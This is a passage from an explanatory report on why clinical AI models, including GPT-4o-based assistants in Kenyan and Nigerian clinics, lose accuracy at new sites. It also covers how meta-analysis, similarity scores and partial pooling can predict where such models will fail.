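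The cervical model needed retraining. Changing only its threshold would have meant sending four in five healthy women for follow-up, while retraining on phone images from other countries restored most of the performance lost with the new camera. The Nigerian pneumonia model seems to have failed in the same way, although that study did not test retraining. In Bangladesh, a new threshold was a partial fix. The model had flagged almost nobody and now found most of the sick children, but the change could not restore its earlier accuracy. Retraining is much harder for a clinic than changing a threshold because it requires access to the model itself and someone with the skill to change it. The retrained model will also need a new threshold.

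COVID-19 in Vietnam may be one of the harder cases, where the inputs lack the information the model needs. Even models trained on the hospitals' own patients did not get far past an AUC of 0.7. The training set was only a few hundred patients, so more records might have helped, but the British results suggest that the missing blood tests mattered. In Britain, the AUC was 0.76 to 0.82 with the 14 shared measurements, and 0.83 to 0.91 with the full set, which included C-reactive protein and detailed white-cell counts. The Vietnamese hospitals did not routinely run some of those tests on admission. Filling in the missing values from similar British patients added almost nothing, because those values contain no new information about the Vietnamese patients. The hospitals would have had to pay for the tests to get that information.

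## Do language models used as clinical assistants break in the same way?

The Oxford COVID-19 model did badly in Vietnam partly because hospitals there did not run some of the blood tests it had used in Britain. A language model that advises health workers depends even more heavily on what somebody has recorded. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, learn from huge collections of text and respond in ordinary language. In a clinic, they usually work from the note a nurse or other health worker has typed, and suggest what to ask, test for or prescribe.

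A new camera or X-ray machine doesn't affect a language model used as a clinical assistant, but the model has only what the health worker asked, measured and wrote down. Its advice may also assume drugs, laboratory tests and disease rates that don't match the clinic's.

### What the note leaves out

In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Kenyan clinical officers train for about three years and treat most patients without a doctor. Njeri thought the boy had a cold. Then a yellow box appeared on her screen with advice to check his heart, because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

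The advice was possible only because somebody had recorded the boy's heart rate. Penda Health, the company that runs Njeri's clinic, wrote the model's instructions so that missing vital signs trigger a red alert. It first did the same for gaps in the patient's history, but relaxed the rule because the alerts came too often (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). The threshold is set by written instructions and examples instead of a number, but setting it involves the same compromise as in tuberculosis screening. If it is too low, staff stop paying attention. No threshold helps with a note that looks complete but is wrong, such as one that records "no chest pain" when nobody asked.

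Language models may also lack local knowledge. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from Penda's clinics in 2024, when clinicians could press a button to get advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They found invented or clinically wrong statements in 50 of the responses. In one, the model expanded "FGC", a local abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". In another, it flagged a blood oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal, though that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

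Such mistakes were rare. The reviewers judged that 99% of the responses agreed with local guidelines, and that seven failed to suit the patient's culture or means. But Penda's clinics are urban and well organised, so they are a fairly easy test of local knowledge. A rural clinic that often runs out of drugs would be a harder test.

Developers can also put local knowledge into the prompt, the standing instructions that go to the model with every note. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompt used at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The prompt lists the seven available tests, rules out imaging, and gives the clinics' rules for treating malaria, typhoid and anaemia. It also includes a warning that patients rarely come back, so the health worker should treat them that day.

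The model didn't always follow these rules. The prompt gave high blood pressure a low priority unless the patient had signs of severe heart disease. But the paper's sample response, about a woman with a painful leg joint, begins with her blood pressure of 163/107 and suggests treating it before giving her naproxen. This is medically defensible because naproxen can raise blood pressure, but the clinics had asked the model not to do it.

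### Penda's first result: fewer errors on paper

By 2025, Penda had rebuilt its tool, AI Consult, to run in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes part of the record, GPT-4o checks it and shows green, yellow or red. The clinician must read a red alert before continuing but can reject the advice. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, since advice is awkward to act on if it arrives after the clinician has explained the plan to the patient.

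Korom and colleagues, several of whom work for Penda or OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who rated the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The paper also reports that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Together, these figures imply that about a third of visits without the tool had a diagnostic error and more than half had a treatment error.

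In follow-up calls, however, only 4.3% of patients seen without the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% of those seen with it, a difference small enough to be chance. If more than half of patients got the wrong treatment and about 96% felt better anyway, many of the errors must have been minor, or the illnesses must have been the kind that clear up without treatment. Some may have been only record-keeping errors. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where errors fell by 32%, but a reviewer can't tell whether a clinician didn't ask a question or just didn't record the answer.

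The measured benefit also depended on the rater. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, rate the visits, the reduction in treatment errors was 22% instead of 13%.

### Why the trial's raw and adjusted results disagree

A randomised trial followed at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, again with GPT-4o (the May 2025 release). Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants who did not know which clinicians had the tool phoned the patients after three days and again after 14. Physicians then decided whether the treatment had failed, meaning that the patient had returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a harm such as a missed diagnosis.

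Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). Before adjustment, the odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool. But after adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial did not show a benefit.

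Two imaginary clinics show how both figures can be right.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, where treatment fails often | 16 of 400 (4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| Clinic B, where it seldom fails | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic. It looks harmful overall because most of the patients seen with it were at clinic A.

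The real trial was lopsided in this way. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. The researchers randomised clinicians, not patients, and with only about six clinicians per clinic, chance could easily put most of them in one group. Agweyu and colleagues don't say why the results point in opposite directions, but this imbalance would explain it if clinics like Zimmerman had more failures than clinics like Pipeline. Differences between individual clinicians could also explain it.

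The adjusted figure is the better estimate, though it relies on a statistical model fitted to 196 failures, about 12 per clinic and two per clinician. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this agreement is partly a product of the method, which pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them.

The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Its best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Under the trial's planning assumptions, confirming an improvement of that size would take roughly 40,000 to 50,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that it would take more than 100,000 for hospital admissions and deaths, which are rarer. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician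 decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have illnesses that clear up without much treatment, which leaves little room for better decisions to change outcomes.

### Better notes, similar prescriptions

The notes did improve with the tool. Physicians reviewed 2,000 of them, and the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for each of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and completeness.

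The treatments and diagnoses the researchers counted changed much less. Among patients with a fever of at least 38°C, 76% got antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. Clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the relevant adults with the tool and 5.5% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the fever group had only 315 patients, so the study could have missed a real effect. Still, the tool let clinicians copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the reviewers may partly have been grading GPT-4o's writing.

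Antibiotics did cost US$0.15 less per patient with the tool, after adjustment, and running the model cost US$0.04. That comparison leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the system.

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and ignored it in 232. The reviewers thought the clinician's choice to follow the advice or not was unjustified in 716 cases, which suggests that clinicians rejected a lot of good advice.

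But a review of alerts, like a tuberculosis study that tests only people above the threshold, can't measure sensitivity, because it leaves out notes with serious mistakes that GPT-4o marked with a green light. It measures only how often an alert was sound, which is roughly the positive predictive value.

### The same patients, seen in person

The Kano experiment was designed to get around the limits of the written record. It covered 660 visits between January and May 2025. The trial's registration, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025), lists the model as the September 2024 version of OpenAI's o1-mini.

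Each patient first saw a community health extension worker. These workers have a three-year diploma and are the only source of care in many Nigerian villages. The health worker examined the patient and wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. The model commented on the plan, and the health worker wrote a second version. A physician then assessed the patient without seeing either plan and provided the actual treatment. Afterwards, the physician rated both plans without knowing which was the second version.

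After receiving the model's advice, health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnoses for 41% and the tests for 33%. They reported that the model had helped them provide better care for 95% of patients.

The physicians saw little difference. They found something wrong with 64% of the original plans, and the model's advice lowered that by 0.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about three points. The share of plans missing a needed medicine fell from 38% to 36%, and missing care instructions fell by a similar amount. Missing diagnoses did not fall, and useless tests rose by about a quarter. These ratings come only from later visits because a software error in the opening weeks always showed physicians the original plan first.

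Abaluck and colleagues also sent the records of 59 patients to academic physicians at a teaching hospital, who had more training than the clinics' own physicians but had never met the patients. The table compares the two groups' ratings of the same plans, adjusted for the order in which the physicians read the plans.

| | Academic physicians, from records | Clinic physicians, who saw the patient |
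|---|---|---|
| Original plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
| Revised plans with an error | 48% | 90% |
| Original plan judged less harmful | 13% | 41% |
| Revised plan judged less harmful | 38% | 34% |

(In the remaining cases, the physician thought that the two plans were equally harmful.)

A health ministry that had only the academic physicians' ratings would have concluded that the model prevented about a quarter of all faulty plans. The physicians who had examined the patients would have said the benefit was small and possibly zero. So an evaluation method can produce a wrong prediction, as it did when the eye-screening studies counted only gradable photographs.

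It is less clear which group was right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model prompted health workers to treat it, and the academic physicians valued this highly. They may have understood the long-term risks better, but the clinic physicians may have known that these patients had come about something else and were unlikely to keep taking the pills. The 59 patients were also not typical, because the researchers chose cases in which the clinic physician had seen serious harm or a large difference between the plans.

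### What the laboratory found

Laboratory tests provide a reference standard that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a plan. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to all patients of suitable age and sex who had relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. The table shows which patients the health workers and physicians would have tested.

| | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anaemia |
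|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a positive result | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| Tested by health worker alone | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| Tested by health worker with the model | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Tested by physician | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Patients counted as negative | 560 | 339 | 400 |
| Tested by health worker alone | 300 | 25 | 37 |
| Tested by health worker with the model | 278 | 38 | 60 |
| Tested by physician | 129 | 11 | 16 |

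(Patients without relevant symptoms count as negative unless a physician's test found otherwise.)

Across the three conditions, the health workers alone would have tested 19 of the 79 people with a positive result. With the model, they would have tested 20 of the 79, but also 14 more people with a negative result. The model moved testing away from malaria and towards anaemia and urinary infection, but it did not pick out the patients who would test positive.

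Abaluck and colleagues conclude that the model was poor at detecting anaemia, since only one of the 27 tests it added was positive, compared with 11% of everyone in the anaemia sample. This is weak evidence, because at a rate of 11% we would expect about three positives, and one or none would occur by chance almost a fifth of the time.

In the one malaria case that the model lost, it correctly advised the health worker to make sure that the test was positive before starting treatment. The health worker instead deleted the test and kept the malaria drugs in the plan, which made the plan worse.

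The study also took place in the dry season, when malaria is rare and cutting malaria tests saves money at little risk. If the same model and prompt gave the same advice in the rainy season, more sick children could go without a diagnosis. A fixed prompt can go out of date in a few months, just as a threshold can after a software update.

The laboratory results also complicate the physicians' role as judges, because a plan that resembled the physician's was not necessarily a good one. The physicians ordered far fewer unnecessary tests than the health workers did, but they would have tested only 16 of the 79 people with a positive result, including four of the 49 with anaemia.

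### Health workers as a filter

Designers of these tools usually rely on the health worker to reject bad advice. In Kano, the researchers told the health workers to expect mistakes and to adopt only what they agreed with. The model made 3.8 suggestions for changes per patient. Just over half would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and about a third would have taken it further away. (The researchers used a newer model, GPT-5, to sort the suggestions.)

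Health workers followed 37% of the suggestions that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have taken it further away, so they hardly distinguished between the two. They did better with general advice to patients, where they followed 34% of the helpful suggestions and 11% of the unhelpful ones. With laboratory tests, the figures were 48% and 45%.

The 2024 safety review at Penda supports the same conclusion. Physicians judged that 115 of the 1,469 responses contained potentially harmful advice, most often an unsuitable medicine or a failure to mention an important possible diagnosis. Clinicians adopted at least part of that advice in 67 of the 115 cases (58%), although they changed their notes in only 38% of all consultations. The tool also removed or reduced a risk in the clinician's original plan in 118 cases. Agweyu and colleagues found no patient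 harmed by the advice.

Penda's quality team had earlier rated 99 responses from the same version of the tool and judged none harmful. At the later review's rate, about eight would have been harmful. The tool is unlikely to have got that much worse in a few months, so the two groups of reviewers probably judged harm differently.

A silent trial, in which staff don't see the model's advice, could measure how often the model is wrong but not what health workers do when it is. In both countries, what health workers did mattered at least as much as how often the model was wrong.

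To test how much poor notes contributed to this result, Abaluck and colleagues replaced the health worker's account of each patient's symptoms and examination with the physician's, left the health worker's plan unchanged, and ran the model again. Suggestions about tests that agreed with the physician's decisions rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and those that went against them fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Suggestions about prescriptions hardly changed. Overall, the model still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's. Poor notes therefore explain only a small part of the result, unless the physicians' notes were also missing a lot.

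These experiments tested models that are now old, and a current model would probably misread fewer abbreviations and give better advice about prescriptions. It still could not account for a symptom that nobody had recorded, and health workers would still have to decide which of its suggestions to follow. The Kano experiment was also demanding, since the health workers would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. They also knew their plans would not affect anyone's treatment.

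### High marks on written questions

Most tests of medical language models use written cases, and the models usually do very well on them. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, gave 507 cases written by Kenyan nurses to five models (GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini-2.5-Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma) and to Kenyan doctors. Physicians who did not know the source of each answer rated the models' answers between 4.25 and 4.72 out of 5 for agreement with guidelines, and the doctors' answers 2.86 on average. The doctors wrote their answers by hand, and more than half of them had been working for less than a year.

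LUMS, a university in Lahore, Pakistan, reports a randomised trial of 58 physicians in which those who used GPT-4o scored 71% for diagnostic reasoning and those who didn't scored 43%. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, apparently an earlier account of the same trial, reports that the physicians first took a course on what such models can and can't do. The course may have helped them use the advice well, and few clinics would provide one. In Nigeria, too, reviewers preferred health workers' written answers when ChatGPT had helped with them, according to *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers Responses to Patient Inquiries*.

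Such scores predicted little about the clinics in Kano, perhaps partly because a written case arrives complete. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026), 101 community health workers in Rwanda recorded 7,143 questions about typical patients. Nurses then discarded 1,534 of the questions (21%) because the 1,534 were inaudible, badly structured or lacked the information needed for a sound answer. Linguists corrected the transcripts of the rest. Leaving out poor questions, like leaving out ungradable photographs, makes the test easier than work in a clinic, where a model also has to deal with poor notes.

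The Rwandan study is more useful on language because the researchers asked the models some questions in English and others in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language. In English, Gemini-2-Flash scored 4.56 out of 5 and GPT-4o scored 4.53, well ahead of local doctors and nurses. Four of the five models scored an average of 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda, but still higher than the doctors and nurses. The fifth, Meditron-70B, an open model adapted for medicine, scored 3.99 in English but gave unusable answers in Kinyarwanda.

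Nobody could have predicted that collapse from the English score, but a few questions in Kinyarwanda would have revealed it within minutes. The other four models declined only slightly, which is much harder to notice and took a panel of experts to measure. The result may not carry over to languages with less written material. Mwaniki and colleagues tested only in English, but they cite evidence that models generally do worse in African languages and that further training in those languages helps.

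A trial in Rwanda is now testing an alternative to the typed note. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* describes a phone app that records the conversation between the health worker and the patient, transcribes it and gives the text to a language model, which suggests a diagnosis and whether to refer the patient. The transcript should include answers that the health worker would not have written down, but it will still lack answers to questions the health worker never asked, and a child's breathing rate if nobody counted it.

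## Can results from other sites show where a model will fail?

A health ministry considering an imported model can often find out for free how well it performed elsewhere. Suppose ten hospitals have measured the model's sensitivity, and the average is 90%. The ministry needs to predict the sensitivity at an eleventh hospital, and the average alone isn't enough because the ten results differ. Some of that variation is due to chance, and the rest is due to the model working better in some hospitals than in others.

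### The average and the next hospital

Random-effects meta-analysis is the standard way to separate real differences between sites from chance. It assumes that each site has its own true sensitivity and that these values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation called τ (tau). Each study estimates its site's true sensitivity with some error, which is larger in small studies. If τ were zero, all ten hospitals would have the same true sensitivity, and their results would differ only by chance.

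Statisticians usually do the sums in log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), because a bell curve has no upper limit and sensitivity cannot exceed 100%. A sensitivity of 90% means odds of nine to one, which is 2.2 on this scale. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, proposed a prediction interval for the true value at a new site:

prediction interval = mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

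SE is the standard error of the average. The multiplier t comes from the t-distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of sites minus two, so it grows quickly when there are few sites.

For the ten hospitals, let τ be 0.6 and SE be 0.2. The 95% confidence interval for the average is 2.2 ± 1.96 × 0.2, which corresponds to a sensitivity of 86% to 93%. For a new hospital, t is 2.306 and √(τ² + SE²) is 0.632, so the interval runs from 0.74 to 3.66, or from 68% to 97%. The model the ministry buys might therefore miss anywhere from one case in 40 to nearly one in three. On the same assumptions, sensitivity at the new hospital has about a 12% chance of being below 80%.

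More studies would help less than one might hope. In this table, only the number of sites changes, while τ and the size of each study stay the same.

| Past sites | Average sensitivity (95% interval) | New site (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82–95% | 0–100% |
| 5 | 84–94% | 52–99% |
| 10 | 86–93% | 68–97% |
| 30 | 88–92% | 72–97% |
| Unlimited | 90% exactly | 74–97% |

Even with unlimited studies, the ministry's range would be 23 points wide, because the hospitals themselves differ by that much. Narrowing it further would require explaining why they differ or testing the model locally.

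Few imported models have results from ten comparable sites. CAD4TB version 7 needed thresholds ranging from 3 to 50 in three studies. With only three results, the formula's interval for a fourth site covers the whole scale from 0 to 100.

*External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a better-documented case, in which researchers tested a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg across 12 studies with 10,014 patients. On average, the model predicted 1.02 clots for each one that occurred, which is excellent. But the confidence interval for that average ran from 0.79 to 1.32, which is wide for so many patients and implies large differences between the studies. A rough calculation from that interval suggests that at a new site the model might predict fewer than half as many clots as occur, or more than twice as many.

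The prediction interval can be unreliable when it is based on few studies. In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) simulated meta-analyses of 3 to 100 studies and found that the usual formula missed its 95% target when studies were few. Some newer methods hit the target on average, but many of their intervals covered nearly every possible new site while others covered far fewer than 95%. A reader with one published interval can't tell which sort it is. This happens mainly because τ is hard to estimate from a handful of sites. If five hospitals happen to have similar results, the estimate of τ will be close to zero and the interval will be reassuringly narrow. *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses* recommends giving a confidence interval for τ as well.

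It also matters which results go into the average. *The efficacy of artificial intelligence in diabetic retinopathy screening* pooled studies of eye-screening software that used different products, cameras and definitions of disease. I², the share of the variation in results that reflects real differences rather than chance, was above 99%. The average of such different studies doesn't predict how well a particular product will work in a particular clinic.

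### Do similar patients mean similar results?

The formula treats the new site as a random draw from the same population as the old ones, which is a poor assumption when the old sites are ten teaching hospitals and the new one is a district clinic. Giving more weight to the hospitals that most resemble the clinic could improve the prediction, but only if the model performs similarly at similar sites.

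The largest body of evidence on this comes from heart disease. *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work*, a report on a registry at Tufts in Boston, covers 1,382 models that estimate a patient's risk from facts such as age and blood pressure. Nobody had externally validated 58% of them. For the others, the researchers graded how closely the patients in each test resembled those used to build the model. They had planned to use one similarity scale for all conditions, but their advisers pointed out that any such scale would have to distinguish between patients who were having a heart attack, had one last month or had one years ago. The researchers therefore wrote separate rules for each of ten conditions.

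They measured the loss of AUC as a share of its margin above 0.5, the value for guessing, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.77 counts as a 10% loss. They also ran 158 tests of their own on patient data from clinical trials.

| New patients, compared with the original ones | Median loss in published tests (middle half) | Median loss in the team's own tests (middle half) |
|---|---|---|
| Closely related | 4% (13% loss to 3% gain) | None done |
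| Related | 9% (28% loss to 4% gain) | 30% (16% to 45%) |
| Distantly related | 17% (42% loss to no change) | 55% (40% to 68%) |

Similarity ranks the groups of tests correctly by performance loss, but it is much less useful for predicting the loss at a single site, at least on the published results. A quarter of the distantly related tests showed no loss, while a quarter of the closely related ones showed a loss of more than 13%. The Logistic EuroSCORE, a model in the registry that predicts deaths after heart surgery, has 94 external validations, with AUCs from 0.48 to 0.90.

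The team's own tests found far bigger losses, partly because patients in a clinical trial tend to resemble one another, which makes them harder to rank. After allowing for this, the losses were 11% and 33%. The report also notes that the people who build a model often run the published tests themselves, which probably makes the results look better. A ministry that forecasts from published studies will probably be somewhat too optimistic.

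Similarity did not help with calibration. The typical error in the predicted risks was half the average risk, and it was no smaller in related patients than in distantly related ones. The chest X-ray networks needed new thresholds even between the NIH and Stanford, so a clinic that closely resembles a successful site may still need its own thresholds.

### Measuring the distance

Expert grading of similarity is slow, so several teams have tried to calculate similarity instead. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, built a model at one American health system to predict kidney injury in hospital patients, and tested it at five others. For moderate or severe injury, the AUC was 0.81 at the original system and between 0.68 and 0.80 at the others. The team computed a distance between each site's data and the original data,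 using the 13 inputs that most affected the model's predictions. The correlation between this distance and the drop in AUC was 0.95.

That would be a very good predictor of failure, since it needs only 13 columns of data and no diagnoses. But it is based on five hospitals, and with so few points, a measured correlation of 0.95 is compatible with a true one of about 0.4. The team also chose 13 inputs because that number gave the best fit. When it repeated the exercise with other starting hospitals and other kinds of model, the correlation was above 0.9 in 16 of 18 cases. This is encouraging, although all 18 used the same six health systems. The size of the effect was also uncertain, as an extra 0.1 of distance might lower AUC by as little as 0.008 or as much as 0.044.

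Some of the differences the distance detected were only in how sites coded their data. The model's second most important input was a code for an injected antibiotic, vancomycin. All five outside systems recorded the drug under different codes, so the input was missing there. Anyone could find such a gap by checking whether the new site records the model's main inputs, and a site with paper records would fail that check. Haemoglobin was a subtler problem, because a high level was associated with more kidney injury at one site and less at another, which a distance between inputs can't detect.

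A single distance for a whole site also hides differences among its patients. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) measured similarity patient by patient. They used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress each patient's record into a few numbers and then rebuild it. The rebuilding error is larger for records unlike those it was trained on, so it can be used to score how unusual each patient is. The developers can train the autoencoder once and send it to other hospitals without sending any patient data.

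The researchers tried this on 10,693 people at five Dutch hospitals who had a new heart valve fitted through a catheter. They held out each hospital in turn and used data from the other four to build a model that predicted death within 30 days. They then sorted the held-out hospital's patients into ten equal groups, from most to least similar to the patients in the training data, and plotted the model's error in each group. Error rose as similarity fell at all five hospitals. At one, it rose gradually across the first nine groups and then jumped in the tenth. An ordinary validation there would have suggested that the model transferred poorly, when most of the error came from a minority of patients whom staff could have identified beforehand and assessed without the model.

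The evidence is weaker than the number of patients suggests. About 3.3% of them died, so the smallest hospital had around 45 deaths, or four or five in each of its ten groups. The main measure of error, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened. It rises when deaths are more common, even if every predicted risk is correct. A perfectly calibrated model scores about 0.03 in a group where everyone has a 3% risk and 0.07 where everyone has an 8% risk. If the strangest patients were also the sickest, which seems likely, some of the rise in the Brier score would have occurred even with a perfectly calibrated model. Drawing the curve also requires confirmed outcomes, although scoring new patients for strangeness does not.

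### Choosing only the relevant studies

*Tailored meta-analysis* (Willis, Coomar and Baragilly, 2019) describes a different approach, discarding past studies that could not have come from a place like the new one. The clinic supplies the prevalence of the disease and the share of tests that come back positive. Only some combinations of sensitivity and specificity could produce both figures. The analyst keeps the studies compatible with those combinations and averages them.

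In *Comparing outcomes from tailored meta-analysis*, Freeman, Willis and colleagues (2022) checked the method using British family doctors' records as an approximation of the truth. They studied a stool test for inflammatory bowel disease, with 14 past studies to choose from.

| Source of the estimate | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| British family doctors' records | 93% | 61% |
| All 14 past studies | 94% | 67% |
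| The 3 studies kept by one selection rule | 87% | 65% |
| The 9 studies kept by another | 98% | 68% |

Selecting the relevant studies made the overall estimate no more accurate than using all of them, even though conditions strongly favored selection, with 7,084 local test results available. This evidence covers only one test for one disease, and half of the 14 studies reported a sensitivity of 100%, which both selection rules handle badly.

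The two local numbers were more informative than the studies. Prevalence was 3.5%, and 40.4% of tests were positive. If the test had caught every case, the remaining 36.9 points would be false alarms, and specificity would be about 62%. If it had caught none, specificity would be about 58%. The true specificity had to lie between these two values, and all three averages of past studies fell outside that range. The same calculation gives almost no information about sensitivity, because when a disease is rare, finding or missing every case barely changes the number of positive tests.

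### What ecologists do with empty regions

Ecologists face a similar problem when they measure soil or wildlife at a few hundred places and train a model on climate and terrain to predict the rest of the world. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, mention a global map of soil worms that covers central Africa with no training samples from there. The model predicts a value for every square on the map, and its own uncertainty estimate may not show which predictions are unreliable. In an example with random forests, a common type of model, the uncertainty range stayed the same width however far the prediction was from the training data.

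Meyer and Pebesma propose defining an "area of applicability", where a model's measured error should still hold. For each new place, they find the most similar training point, giving more weight to the inputs that matter most to the model. They then divide the distance to that point by the average distance between training points to get a score. In their worked example, the nearest point is 2.46 away and the average distance is 2.29, so the score is 1.07.

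Each training point gets a score based on its distance to the nearest training point outside its cross-validation group, and the cut-off is the 95th percentile of those scores. In 972 simulations, the error inside the area matched the cross-validation error almost exactly, and the error outside it was considerably larger. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) provides free software for the calculation.

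A health version could leave a site blank when its patients or images are too unlike those in the validation studies. For X-rays, the distance would have to be calculated from a network's internal summary of each image, as Ahmed and colleagues did with photographs of the cervix. But the ecological results are too optimistic a guide for medicine. Each simulation used one formula to link climate to the outcome across all of Europe, so only an unfamiliar climate could make predictions fail. A clinic's X-rays can resemble those in the validation studies even when the disease behind them is different.

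### Building a reliability map

These pieces can be combined into a reliability map, a table or chart of a model's expected performance by site, device and patient group, with the uncertainty shown. Dividing the data this way quickly leaves few cases in each cell. For example, 300 confirmed cases split among five sites, three X-ray machines and four patient groups average only five per cell. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) notes that evaluators usually drop such small groups or lump them together as "other".

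Partial pooling is the alternative. Each cell's estimate is a compromise between its own results and those of other cells, and the fewer results it has, the more it borrows. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, give the weight on a cell's own result as

weight = σ² ÷ (σ² + d)

where σ² is the variance between cells and d is the sampling variance of the cell's result. A small cell has a large d and therefore a small weight.

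Suppose a model found 9 of 12 tuberculosis cases, or 75%, in a clinic with a portable X-ray machine. At other sites it finds about 90%. The analyst treats that outside experience as 20 extra cases, 18 of them found, and adds them to the clinic's 12. The estimate becomes 27 of 32, or 84%, and the 95% interval narrows from 43–95% on the clinic's own cases to about 70–95%.

Choosing 20 assumes that true sensitivity varies between cells with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. If cells varied twice as much, the outside experience would count for only about four cases, and the estimate would be 79%. The pooled estimate therefore depends again on τ, or a very similar quantity, and τ is the quantity that a few validation studies estimate least well.

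Here is part of an imaginary map, using the same 18 of 20.

| Cell | Cases found | Own result | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| District hospital, fixed machine, adults without HIV | 110 of 120 | 92% | 91% |
| Clinic, portable machine, adults without HIV | 9 of 12 | 75% | 84% |
| Clinic, portable machine, adults with HIV | 1 of 3 | 33% | 83% |
| Screening van, portable machine, adults with HIV | None tested | None | 90% |

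The last row has the same problem as the map of soil worms. Nobody has tested the model on anyone in that cell, yet the calculation gives the cell a better figure than the clinic's. A map used to decide where to deploy the model should leave that cell blank.

Pooling works when the cells are reasonably alike. Kawano and colleagues tested it on a language model benchmark and on human ratings of a deployed system, where they had every result and could check the estimates. Pooling gave better estimates than using each cell's own data alone. *Model-based metrics* (2021) found that for small patient groups, similar methods gave much narrower intervals and were often more accurate. It also warns that "there is no substitute for better data", and that the groups' estimates become correlated. If the large sites' results are too optimistic, the estimates for every small cell will be biased in the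 same direction.

### How pooling can hide a failure

Suppose the clinic's portable machine cuts sensitivity to 50%, and the model finds exactly half of the cases there. The pooled estimate is 83% with four confirmed cases, 75% with 12, 63% with 40 and 54% with 200. If a programme requires 70%, the estimate would be acceptable until the clinic had more than 20 confirmed cases, by which point the model would have missed at least ten. Pooling gives the least weight to results from small, unusual sites, where a model is most likely to fail.

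Two precautions reduce the danger. The first is to have each cell borrow mainly from similar cells. Kawano and colleagues describe a version in which cells are grouped into larger categories and borrow from their own category first. If cells with portable machines borrow mainly from each other, a fault common to such machines will show up in all of those cells instead of disappearing into the overall average. Judging by the phone pictures of the cervix, device is a sensible category to start with.

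The other precaution is to keep the raw counts beside the pooled estimates and check whether the counts are surprising. If cells vary as much as the 18 of 20 implies, a cell with 12 cases will get 9 of 12 or worse about 15% of the time. On a map with 100 such cells, about 15 would look that bad even if nothing unusual were going on, and investigating them all would waste a lot of sputum tests. A result of 6 of 12 or worse should turn up in fewer than one cell in 100. The pooled estimate for a cell with 6 of 12 is 75%, which looks tolerable, but the raw count is good reason to stop and find out what is wrong.

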